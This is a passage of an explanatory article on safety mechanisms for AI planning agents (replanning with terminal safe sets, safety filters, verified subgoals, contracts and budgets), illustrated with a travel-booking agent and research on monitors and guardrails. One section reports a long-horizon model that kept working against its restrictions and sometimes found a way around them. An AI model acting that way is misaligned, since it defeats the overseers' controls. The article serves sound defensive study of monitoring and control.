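# Safety mechanisms for AI planning agents: replanning, verified subgoals and resource budgets

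## What are these mechanisms, and what can go wrong without them?

An AI planning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by predicting and comparing the results of different action sequences. Oil refineries and experimental robots have used such planners since the early 1970s. Many recent planners use large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text and can also operate other software. These agents can search websites, edit files, send messages and pay for things.

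Three mechanisms help keep a planning agent within limits. In model-predictive replanning, the agent plans several steps ahead but executes only the first one or few, then observes the result and plans again. A verified subgoal is an intermediate condition that something other than the planner checks before the agent continues. A resource budget caps what the agent may consume or put at risk. These mechanisms limit the harm that a wrong prediction, a bad step or a run of small losses can do, but they don't improve the agent's goals.

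### The vocabulary of planning

Suppose that an agent has to book a conference trip, which means a flight, a hotel and the conference registration. It may spend at most $1,000. It may make at most 12 tool calls, a tool call being any request that the agent sends to outside software, whether to search, to book or to cancel. And its exposure may not exceed $300, where exposure is the loss that would remain if the agent stopped now and recovered everything recoverable. These are the offers:

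| Item | Price | On cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $520 | Refund minus a $60 fee |
| Flight B | $380 | No refund |
| Hotel, flexible rate | $330 | Full refund |
| Hotel, fixed rate | $250 | No refund |
| Conference registration | $100 | No refund |

The cheaper flight and the cheaper hotel rate are the ones that lock the money in.

All three limits are hard budgets, which means no single run may exceed them. A cap on the average over many runs would be much weaker. A hundred trips could average $1,000 even if one cost $10,000, as long as the other 99 cost about $909 each.

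An action is anything the agent can do that may change the world or the agent's information about it. The state is the set of facts that affect what can happen next, such as which bookings exist, how much money and how many tool calls remain, and which seats the airline still has. The agent rarely has the whole state, so it relies on a record that it builds from its tools' replies.

The world model is whatever the agent, or a program that checks its work, uses to predict what an action will do. It may be a set of equations, hand-written rules or an LLM's learned expectations about how booking sites behave. If s₀ is the present state and a₁ the first action, the world model f predicts the next state, s₁ = f(s₀, a₁). A plan is a finite sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The agent predicts its outcome by applying f to each action in turn, starting from s₀ and using each predicted state to predict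 the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying and checking what such agents do, defines an LLM agent's plan in nearly the same way, as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, each paired with the state that precedes it.

The horizon is the number of future steps a plan covers. With a horizon of one purchase, the booking agent would compare the two flights without considering how much either would leave for the hotel. With a longer horizon, it would include the hotel and the registration in the comparison, but it would need more computation and would have to predict further ahead, where predictions are less certain.

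A constraint is a condition that every plan must satisfy, however good the plan is otherwise. The agent should keep the price of the trip low, but it may accept a higher price for a better departure time as long as the price doesn't exceed the $1,000 ceiling.

An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effects with any later action. Buying flight B is irreversible because the agent cannot recover the $380. Buying flight A is nearly reversible because cancelling returns all but $60. The line is often harder to draw when refunds aren't involved. An agent can undo the deletion of a file if there is a backup, but it cannot unsend a message that someone has read.

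### Three ways for a plan to fail

The longer a plan is, the further its predictions drift from reality. If each of the booking agent's predictions has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that a 12-step plan unfolds exactly as predicted is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A hotel rate may rise while the agent is still comparing flights, leaving the original plan based on the old rate. After each step, model-predictive replanning discards the rest of the plan and computes a new one from the state the agent has observed. But if the step that revealed the error was a non-refundable purchase, the new plan cannot undo it. Having an acceptable plan now also does not guarantee that one will exist after the next step. Control theorists call this guarantee recursive feasibility, and a designer has to build it in.

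A long plan can also hide a bad step. For example, the booking agent might misread an overnight flight and reserve the hotel from the wrong date. Every later step may be consistent with that date, and the agent's summary of the trip will read well. Dantas and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of plans from LLMs, which can be fluent and coherent but still break a rule about order, such as the rule that a user must log in before the system releases data. They cite a 2024 benchmark of 2,000 test cases on which none of 16 popular LLM agents scored above 60%. That figure concerns safe behaviour in general rather than hidden steps in particular, and newer models may well do better. A verified subgoal interrupts the plan while an error is still easy to fix. Before the agent pays for the hotel, a separate program might read the arrival date from the airline's confirmation and compare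 it with the hotel request. The program should be separate because a planner that has misread a date once is likely to misread it again when it reviews its own work. The check would still pass a hotel with the right dates in the wrong city, because it covers only what its designer thought to check.

Losses can also build up over several actions. Suppose that the agent books flight A, finds something slightly better, cancels, and repeats this until it has cancelled five times. It has now lost $300 in fees and used ten of its 12 tool calls, and it holds no ticket. A rule that asks for approval of any loss above $100 would never have applied, because each fee was below that amount. A budget keeps a running total, so it counts all five fees together. Deciding what to include in the total takes some care, because money in a refundable booking is not yet lost but is still at risk. A budget also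 limits only how much a bad plan can lose, and doesn't check whether the agent spent the money sensibly.

### Where the ideas come from

Replanning over a moving horizon developed in the process industries as model predictive control. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the procedure. At each interval, the controller uses an explicit model of the plant to compute a sequence of future adjustments, sends only the first one to the plant, and repeats the calculation at the next interval with new measurements. The survey traces the idea to a moving-horizon controller described by Propoi in 1963 and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, and dates the first application of Shell Oil's version to 1973. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) credits that version to one engineer, Charles Cutler, whose 1969 thesis proposal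 already called for feedback to compensate for prediction errors. Cutler got to try it when a strike kept him inside Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months.

Qin and Badgwell explain that the most profitable way to run a process unit often lies where several constraints meet, so a useful controller has to work close to its limits without crossing them. Earlier optimal control theory generally left constraints out. Predictive control includes them in the calculation, so the controller can anticipate a violation several steps ahead and avoid it. An agent with a tight travel budget faces much the same problem as a refinery controller, because it also has to plan close to a limit without exceeding it.

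Checking a plan while a machine carries it out began with a battery-powered robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS wrote the plans. It had a description of each action's preconditions (what must be true before the action) and effects (which statements the action adds to the world model and which it deletes). When the preconditions of a useful action did not yet hold, they became a new subgoal, and STRIPS looked for an action that would achieve them. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. At every step, it had to determine whether the plan so far had produced the expected results, which portion had to come next for the task to succeed, and whether the robot could carry out that portion in the current state of the world (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*).

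PLANEX worked out a minimal set of facts for each point in the plan. If those facts hold and the remaining actions work as described, the rest of the plan will complete the task. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces an imagined run in which a robot has to push three boxes together and its world model contains three errors. The model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it, adds it to the model and tries again. When it finds that two of the boxes are already side by side, it skips the step that would have pushed them together. At the closed door, no remaining part of the plan applies, so PLANEX calls STRIPS to plan a new route. PLANEX had let the robot set out for that door because it compared the plan with the stored model, which showed the door as open.

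A check that outsiders can trust also needs an agreed definition of what counts as passing. Planning researchers reached one around their third international competition, whose entrants generated more than 5,000 plans. Howey and Long (2003) recount in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* that the organisers had first fixed the exact meaning of PDDL2.1, the language used to state the competition's problems. This gave everyone the same definition of a valid plan, which let Howey and Long write VAL, a program that tests plans automatically.

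Resource budgets have more varied origins. Linear programming, a technique that operations researchers developed in the 1940s, finds the quantities x that maximise a profit c·x subject to limits of the form Ax ≤ b. Each row of A records how much of one resource the activities use, and the matching entry of b records how much is available. Cutler meant to use the same technique in the refinery. The proposal that Skogestad and Adams reprint was to find the most profitable set of control moves within the limited range of every valve and compressor. Later work on resource-bounded agents treated the planner's own computing time as a limited resource too. If an agent deliberates for too long, the situation it planned for may change, so it needs a rule for when to stop deliberating and act. A cap on tool calls also limits deliberation, because searches and comparisons count towards it as well as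 purchases.

### Agents that run for days

Refinery controllers have long run without a break, but their actions are few and their engineers know them all in advance. LLM agents have a far wider range of actions, and their runs are getting longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks without supervision at each step. Many existing controls judge one action at a time and block it, allow it or ask the user. During limited internal use, the company found that this was not enough. Earlier models had stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and in some cases found a way around it. Steps that looked acceptable individually could add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company's models had also become worse at retaining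 their instructions over long runs, which it then tried to correct through training.

The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can halt it until the user has checked it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it includes no rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. The episodes also involve a model that worked against its restrictions, which is a harder problem than a booking agent that loses track of its fees. Still, they are first-hand evidence that approving actions one by one can fail to control a long run.

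Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring, in which a program watches the agent's actions as they happen and can block them, as the most mature way of enforcing limits on LLM agents. Its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps, and they found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task's plan.

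## How does replanning after each step keep an agent safe?

Control theory has a safety guarantee that covers a whole run, but Dantas and colleagues could not find one for LLM agents. The guarantee requires both replanning and a rule about where each plan has to end. Without that rule, an agent can measure the world accurately and replan after every step, and still reach a state from which it cannot avoid breaking a limit.

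### The planning problem and the loop

At every step the agent solves what control engineers call a finite-horizon problem. Let s₀ be the state that the agent has just observed, f the world model and n the horizon. The agent looks for actions a₁, …, aₙ that minimise the total predicted cost

cost(s₀, a₁) + cost(s₁, a₂) + … + cost(sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

subject to four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
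| sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) for every step i | Each state follows from the previous one as the world model predicts |
| aᵢ ∈ A for every step i | The agent is able and permitted to take each action |
| sᵢ ∈ S for every step i | Each predicted state respects the limits |
| sₙ ∈ T | The plan ends in the terminal safe set |

The terminal safe set T contains states in which the agent can stay within its limits forever by following a simple rule the designer already knows. For a car, T might contain every state in which the car is stopped and clear of obstacles, and the rule would be to keep the brake on.

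The agent executes only a₁, the first action of its plan. It then observes the resulting state, which may differ from the predicted s₁, uses it as the new s₀ and solves the problem again. A car that replans ten times a second always has a plan that ends with the car stopped, but it rarely stops, because a newer plan replaces the old one before the braking begins.

### How an agent can replan into a trap

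Suppose that the booking agent looks only one purchase ahead and has no terminal condition. It starts with the hotel and takes the fixed rate because it costs $250 rather than $330. This purchase is within every limit, since the agent has spent $250 of its $1,000 and its exposure is $250 against a cap of $300. But flight A would now raise the exposure to $310, and flight B would raise it to $630, so no amount of replanning can complete the trip within the limits. The only combination that satisfied all the limits was flight A, the flexible hotel rate and the registration, at a price of $950 and an exposure of $160.

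The booking agent can stop where it is without exceeding any limit, but a moving car may not have that option. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 5 metres per second each second, a car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall and has no room to steer, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a collision is already unavoidable. A planner with a one-second horizon would miss the danger even with correct measurements and correct predictions for that second, because it would check only the next 20 metres.

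A longer horizon helps, but no finite horizon is long enough for every case. The terminal condition instead rules out any plan that doesn't end somewhere safe. This makes a short horizon more restrictive. A car that must be able to plan a full stop within one second can never go faster than 5 metres per second, while a four-second horizon lets it drive at 20.

### Why an acceptable plan continues to exist

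The terminal condition guarantees that an acceptable plan will still exist after the next step, a property called recursive feasibility. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) sketches the standard proof, which builds the next plan from the old one.

Suppose the problem has a solution a₁\*, …, aₙ\* with predicted states s₁\*, …, sₙ\*, the last of which lies in T. The agent executes a₁\*. If the world model is exact, the agent is now in s₁\*. The remaining n − 1 actions of the old plan lead from there through s₂\*, …, sₙ\*, and all of these states respect the limits because the old plan had to. The new plan needs one more action to reach the full length n. Since sₙ\* lies in T, there is a permitted action ã that keeps the system in T, so f(sₙ\*, ã) ∈ T. Therefore

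a₂\*, a₃\*, …, aₙ\*, ã

is an acceptable plan from the new state. The same argument works after the next step and after every later one. The agent doesn't have to use this leftover plan, and it will often find a cheaper one. The proof needs only that the leftover plan exists.

For the booking agent, T could contain the states in which it holds a flight, a hotel and the registration and is within all its limits. Doing nothing keeps it there. With a horizon of three purchases, the agent can't start with the fixed-rate hotel, because no plan that begins that way reaches T. It might start with flight A instead. The leftover plan is then to book the flexible hotel, buy the registration and do nothing. If T contained every state in which the agent can stop without exceeding a limit, the proof would still hold, but it would no longer guarantee a trip, and the agent could again make purchases that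 prevent it from completing the trip within its limits.

The proof assumes that an acceptable plan exists at the start, that the world model predicts the effect of each action exactly, and that the agent observes its state correctly. Every state in T must be within the limits and have a permitted action that leads back into T. The limits and the available actions must stay the same during the run. The agent must also find an acceptable plan in time or have kept the leftover one. Travel booking easily breaks these assumptions. For example, if the flexible rate rises from $330 to $400 after the agent has bought flight A, the trip will cost $1,020 and the leftover plan can no longer be used.

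Engineers can weaken the assumption about the model by planning with a margin. If they know how large the prediction errors can be, or how probable errors of each size are, they can plan with tighter limits so that the real system stays within the original ones. The proof then holds only while the errors match the assumed bounds or probabilities.

### Checking actions that another system proposes

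The methods so far use one calculation to pursue the task and keep within the limits, but designers can also separate the two jobs. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a learning program proposes an action, and a predictive safety filter decides whether to let it through. The filter needs no information about how the action was chosen, and a person could propose it instead of a program. The paper compares the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. Such a system only has to keep the car safe, so it is generally easier to build than one that drives well.

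The filter solves nearly the same problem as before, but it minimises the distance between the proposed action and the first action of a plan that ends in T, instead of optimising performance on the task. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the distance is zero and the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that can. The filter therefore works out a backup path to safety before the system takes each action.

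Sometimes the filter can't find a new path of the full length. This can happen even with an exact model, because the 2018 paper places weaker conditions on T than the proof above does. It requires a known controller that keeps the system within its limits once it has reached T, but that controller may leave T, so the old plan can't always be extended by one step. When the filter finds no full-length path, it shortens the horizon by the number of steps taken since it last found one and solves the problem again. This shorter problem has a solution, because the unused part of the stored path is one. If the filter finds no new full-length path before the stored one runs out, the system is in T and the known controller takes over.

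The paper's full version allows for an uncertain model learned from data. It defines safety as a probability p that the system respects all its limits at every step of the run. This is much stricter than requiring the same probability at each step separately. A filter with an independent 99% chance of success at each step would get through 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

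A filter can turn a car's wheel slightly less than the driver wanted because steering angles have an obvious distance between them. This doesn't carry over easily to software agents, since there is no obvious distance between actions like booking a flight and sending an email. A filter for tool calls would mostly have to accept a call or replace it with a different one, which its designer would have to supply.

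The backup path also lets a predictive filter permit more states. Before predictive filters, engineers typically computed a set of safe states in advance and intervened whenever the system was about to leave it. According to the 2021 paper, such a set is very difficult to compute in general, and engineers have had to accept overly cautious approximations or work only with systems that have three or four state variables. A predictive filter can start with a small, cautious T because it also permits every state from which the system can reach T within the horizon.

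### What happens after a surprise

The filter can fail when an action is most needed. If a gust of wind or a sudden price change pushes the system into a state from which no acceptable path to T exists, the optimisation problem has no solution and the filter produces no action.

The usual remedy is to soften the constraints. A limit of the form c(s) ≤ 0 becomes c(s) ≤ ξ, where the slack ξ is zero or more and measures how far the plan may exceed the limit. The filter first finds the smallest total slack that makes some plan possible, then uses that slack to find the action closest to the proposed one. When the original problem has a solution, the slack is zero and the softened filter gives the same answer as the strict one.

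Simple softening always produces an action, but that action may never bring the system back inside its limits. The method that Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed in 2021 adds a way to recover. It makes the limits gradually stricter for later steps in the plan and penalizes the distance between the plan's last state and the safe set. With a suitable design, the total of slack and penalty falls at every step until it reaches or approaches zero, and the system returns to the states from which the strict filter works. The proof covers starting points within a certain region around those states, and the paper demonstrates the recovery in simulations of a simple two-dimensional system and a vehicle.

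A designer must decide which limits can be softened. After the hotel's price rise, the booking agent could exceed its budget by $20 to complete the trip, or cancel the flight, lose $60 and stay within the budget without a trip. If the price ceiling has slack and the requirement to complete the trip doesn't, solving the softened problem will lead the agent to overspend. A hard budget therefore shouldn't have any slack. The 2021 method can relax only conditions on states, and conditions on actions remain strict, so a designer could enforce the budget with a condition on actions that forbids any payment above the remaining budget.

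### Recovery for language-model agents

An LLM agent usually has no equations that describe its surroundings, and its state is a stretch of text. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) adapted the safety filter to such agents by having a small language model learn the parts that an engineer would otherwise calculate. They started from the observation that most LLM guardrails, which are programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, can only block what they find unsafe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next command may cause the accident.

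Their method begins with a margin, a number that shows how far the world is from failure. In the driving test it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping test it is the budget minus the total of the cart. The safety value of a state is then

V(state) = the largest value, over all ways of acting, of the smallest margin from now on.

In the driving test, V is the closest the car will come to a collision if it steers as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent the failure, so V distinguishes these states from ones that only look dangerous.

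The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is small for an LLM, to estimate this value for each possible action. The model acted in a simulator, and they adjusted it according to the margins that followed. If the estimated value of the agent's proposed action is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardrail, called ReGuard, replaces it with an action that it estimates to have a high value. ReGuard works from a text description of the situation and doesn't need access to the agent's internals, so it can protect several different agents.

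In the driving test, a model reads a written description of the road and chooses between steering left, steering right and going straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another LLM's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
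| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the guardrail that could see everything, and training on real outcomes worked much better than training on another model's safety labels. The comparison with the GPT models is less informative, because they had no training for this road and much stronger models have appeared since. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to rescue the car. Of the actions from which its own recovery later failed, it classified only 56% as unsafe.

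The shopping test used a simulated shop with a $50 budget and allowed at most five items to be removed before checkout. ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the untrained version of the same model. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget, without special training. With only eight cases, a difference of two carts is weak evidence. In a third test, the guardrail advised a language model simulating a human driver, and intervened only when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. It raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. But the researchers gave it the correct steering action in advance, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

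To compare recovery with refusal, Pandya and colleagues used the guardrails with three Llama agents of different sizes in the driving test. The refusing guardrail was a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, which they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. It had the lowest failure rate because a refusal ended the simulation before the crash. The agents reached the goal no more often with it than they did alone, whereas every agent had its highest success rate with ReGuard. A real car can't avoid a crash by ending a simulation, so the refusing guardrail's failure rate would not stay as low on a road. A booking agent can often stop safely, and a refusal then does little harm beyond leaving the task unfinished.

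Giving the retrained LlamaGuard a recovery policy barely improved safe success, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of cases driving by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that would cause an immediate failure, so it often flagged the danger too late for the car to recover. A monitor has to intervene while its particular fallback still works, so it has to take account of what that fallback can do. ReGuard derives its monitor and fallback from the same estimate, which explains much of its advantage.

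None of this carries the guarantee of the control-theory version. ReGuard estimates whether a backup path exists, rather than finding one and checking it against the limits before each action. A failure rate of almost 19% shows how much safety can be lost by relying on an estimate. The method also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably and one fixed definition of failure for the guardrail to learn, which are both easier to provide for a driving game than for an agent that handles somebody's correspondence.

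### How often to replan

Refinery controllers replan at fixed intervals, but an LLM agent may need a lengthy model call each time it replans. If the agent's world model were exact and nothing else changed, it could carry out several steps of an acceptable plan before replanning and be as safe as if it replanned after every step. Replanning helps when the agent learns something new from an observation, so its value depends on how quickly the world departs from the plan.

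*Introducing the Tileworld* describes a test bed for this question, in which a simulated robot acts in a world that changes unpredictably while the robot deliberates. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents used time deliberating that they could have spent acting. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

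An agent can also decide case by case whether to replan. In *Towards probabilistic plan management*, Hiatt and Simmons (2007) had a system replan only when a constraint violation had become probable enough, even if the current plan as written already contained a conflict. In their simulations, this saved much of the time spent on replanning without an undue loss of quality.

These experiments measure how much an agent achieves for its effort. A bold agent in Tileworld that overlooks a change loses some points and moves on, but a booking agent that overlooks one may buy a non-refundable ticket based on an old price. For safety, an agent should therefore decide when to replan based on its next action as well as the pace of change. A booking agent can make ten searches in a row without replanning and lose very little, but it should check the price and replan immediately before it pays.

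Frequent replanning also creates a risk, because each new plan may use resources that a later step needs. NASA's engineers faced this problem with the onboard scheduler for the Mars 2020 rover, which reschedules several times during a Martian day as activities finish early or late. Some activities are mandatory, while others come in several sizes, such as a mosaic of images that takes 100, 200 or 400 seconds. The rover's computer was too weak to search through the alternatives and undo a bad choice. Agrawal and colleagues, whose paper appears in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Integrated Planning, Acting, and Execution* (Roberts, Vaquero and colleagues, 2019), therefore calculated in advance how much time and energy the remaining mandatory activities would need. During the day, the scheduler may choose a larger mosaic only if it leaves that amount untouched. Like a terminal safe set,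 this condition keeps later scheduling problems solvable however often the scheduler replans.

### Dead ends

In planning research, a dead end is a state from which no path leads to the goal. The fixed-rate hotel led the booking agent into one. A program that its own creators described as a strawman showed how much dead ends matter to an agent that relies on replanning.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the planner that won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, held in 2004. Most of its rivals reasoned explicitly about probabilities, but FF-Replan removed them from the problem and used a fast conventional planner to find a plan. It followed that plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from the new state. The winning version assumed that every action would have its most likely outcome. A later version treated each possible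 outcome as a separate action, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurred, and in the paper's tests it outperformed all the entrants of the 2006 competition.

Two problems from 2004 show where the method works. In both, a car has to reach its destination and may get a flat tyre on the way. In one version, the driver can call a breakdown service for a penalty, and FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 trials. In the other, there is no such service, only one of the two routes has spare tyres, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the journey. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while the best competitor succeeded in all 30. FF-Replan used the same replanning method in both versions, but in the second the car was often stranded with no way to reach its destination.

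Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, replied by identifying the problems on which a planner does worse if it ignores probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their paper, lists the conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must influence which one it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing well, at a point where the riskier choice may still lead to the goal. If the riskier choice could never reach the goal, even a planner that ignored probabilities would avoid it.

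Their smallest example has a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker, but in the version that Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote for a later competition, the climber dies with probability 0.4. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it because it takes one action and the rescue takes two. A planner that assumes it can choose the outcome does the same. If the climber dies, neither planner can correct the mistake by replanning. One way of removing chance from the problem does work here, which is to give each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. The successful climb then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and the rescue has none. But the same method gives poor plans in many other problems.

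Looking ahead at several possible futures helps more, if the planner does it in the right way. Yoon and colleagues outline a method that draws random futures, finds the best plan for each one and takes the most common first action. In its simplest form, this method would still wrongly choose the climb in the roof example, because the climb succeeds in 60% of the futures and is the shortest plan in all of those. Yoon and colleagues also tried simulating each available action many times, letting FF-Replan continue from wherever it led, and comparing the average results. In the roof example, this method would include the falls in the climb's average. In a competition problem with exploding blocks, it improved on plain FF-Replan by a significant margin. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) presents a more developed planner based on random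 futures. This planner beat FF-Replan on many problems, though the paper also gives examples in which it goes wrong.

A safety filter would settle the roof problem without any averaging. It would reject the climb, because one possible outcome has no path to a safe state, and accept the call for help. It would also keep the car on the road that has spare tyres. But a filter that accepts only actions certain to be safe is useless where every action carries some risk. In a driving problem from the 2006 competition, even waiting at a red light had a slim chance of killing the driver, so the filter would have rejected every action. The designer then has to decide how much risk to accept, and the planner has to look for the course of action most likely to avoid the dead ends. Camacho, Muise and McIlraith (2016) developed a method for that search in *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*,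 and explain that earlier methods either could not handle large problems or did so by producing worse solutions.

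## What makes a subgoal checkable, and what does passing the check show?

Verifying a subgoal shows whether an agent's last step produced what the rest of the plan needs, whereas a safety filter only determines whether the agent can still reach safety. A subgoal is checkable if something other than the planner can determine whether it holds, using evidence the planner didn't write. For example, a simple program can check that a hotel's dates match the flight's, but no program can check that "the hotel is convenient". Matching dates is a much narrower condition than what the traveller wants, and most problems with checks come from this difference between what is checked and what is wanted.

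### Before, during and after

A program can check a plan before the agent executes any of it, check each action when the agent proposes it, or check the result afterwards. Dantas and colleagues classify the 38 studies in their review the same way.

Checking the whole plan can reveal a problem before the agent acts. If the booking agent plans to pay for the hotel before settling the travel dates, a program can reject the plan before the agent spends any money. The check can also cover later duties, such as sending the traveller an itinerary after the last booking. But it relies on predictions, so it can't detect that a hotel has raised its price since the agent made the plan.

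A check on a proposed action can use the current price and block the payment before it goes through, but it usually covers only the past and the proposed action. For example, a simple check on spending and exposure would have allowed the fixed-rate hotel, even though buying it first ruled out the rest of the trip.

Only a check on the result can show that a tool did something different from what the agent requested, such as booking the wrong night. The agent can then cancel the booking if it is refundable. Otherwise the check comes too late to prevent the loss, but it can still stop the agent from basing later steps on the mistake.

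Blocking individual bad actions doesn't necessarily lead to a good outcome. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service agents in which a guardrail blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This explanation is plausible, since blocking an action doesn't show the agent what to do instead. But this is a single study, and the review gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine principal claims.

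### Contracts

A contract states what must hold before an action or sub-plan (its precondition) and what it guarantees afterwards (its postcondition). STRIPS already described its robot's actions by their preconditions and effects. A contract applies the same idea to a whole sub-plan. The booking agent's trip could consist of three:

| Sub-plan | Must hold before | Guaranteed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
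| Flight | $1,000 unspent, exposure $0 | Ticket confirmed, arrival date on record, at least $430 unspent, exposure at most $200 |
| Hotel | Arrival date on record, at least $430 unspent, exposure at most $200 | Room confirmed from that date, at least $100 unspent, exposure at most $200 |
| Registration | At least $100 unspent, exposure at most $200 | Registration confirmed, exposure at most $300 |

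Flight A satisfies the flight contract because it leaves $480 and an exposure of $60. Flight B breaks it with an exposure of $380. The fixed-rate hotel breaks the hotel contract because it would raise the exposure from $60 to $310. Each sub-plan's guarantee includes everything the next one requires, so if all three satisfy their contracts, the trip stays within its price and exposure limits.

Once a checker has established that the hotel sub-plan meets its contract from every state that satisfies the precondition, any larger plan can use the sub-plan as if it were a single tool, without another check of its steps. A designer could also replace the flight with a train journey under the same contract without rechecking the hotel sub-plan. Separate contracts do remove some flexibility. A $580 ticket would violate the flight contract even if a $310 hotel made the whole trip affordable.

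### How guarantees combine

A sub-plan that depends on other people's computers is rarely certain to succeed. If a plan has ten subgoals and each holds with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, which is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. All ten therefore hold with probability at least 0.90, even if the failures are related. If each subgoal has a 0.99 chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the probability that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. To get the whole plan to 0.99, each subgoal would need about 0.999.

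This arithmetic is only useful if the 0.99 applies to the states in which the agent actually starts each sub-plan. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, worked out what this requires for agents that learn by trial and error. They divide a task among subsystems. Each subsystem has a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a required probability p, and it must satisfy

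P(reach F within T, starting from s) ≥ p for every state s in I.

Each subsystem's exit states must also lie either entirely inside or entirely outside the entry states of any other, so that the same next subsystems are available wherever it finishes. A planner can then use a simple model in which each subsystem is one action that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends the task in failure. Neary and colleagues prove that the real system is at least as likely to complete the task as this model predicts. Their proof matches each successful route through the model with a separate set of real runs that is at least as probable, then adds up the probabilities to get the bound.

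The words "every state s in I" are essential. A hotel subsystem that always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states and never from the tenth has an average success rate of 90%. But if the flight subsystem always finishes in that tenth state, the pair always fails.

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth where each move had a 10% chance of turning into a different one and touching lava ended the run. The whole system had to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, and their software used that figure to calculate a requirement for each subsystem. It first chose the shortest route, which passed through rooms with lava. The subsystem for the top lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The software then recalculated the requirements, switched to a route without lava and trained the subsystems along it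 until the predicted success rate for the task exceeded 0.95. In another experiment, the researchers reused trained subsystems in new labyrinths. For one of these, the software correctly predicted that the combined subsystems would meet the requirement before the agent had taken any steps there.

The experiments don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, which require a bound on the success rate from every entry state. The researchers instead estimated each subsystem's average success rate from 300 trial runs that began in randomly chosen entry states. These estimates are not very precise when success rates are high. A subsystem with a true rate of 0.99 would complete 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record only just supports a claim of 0.99. The predictions still agreed closely with the measured success of the whole system. For an LLM agent, the entry states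 would be harder to list because they include whatever text the agent has read so far.

### Soteria: proving properties of a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to LLM agents that call tools. Its system combines all three kinds of check. Before the system can work in a new domain, an LLM translates the organisation's policy and tool descriptions into logical formulas, which people then review. Some formulas are contracts for single tools, and others are rules about a sequence of calls. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a reservation, it must have called a tool that confirms that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of the trip.

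For each task, an LLM writes a plan as a guarded transition system, a flowchart whose nodes are stages of the procedure. An arrow between two stages can carry a tool call. It can also have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the agent may follow the arrow. One plan in the paper looks up a reservation and calculates the hours since booking. If the result is 24 hours or less, the agent cancels the reservation, and otherwise it tells the customer that it can't. The plan omits the check for flights already flown, though it looks sensible.

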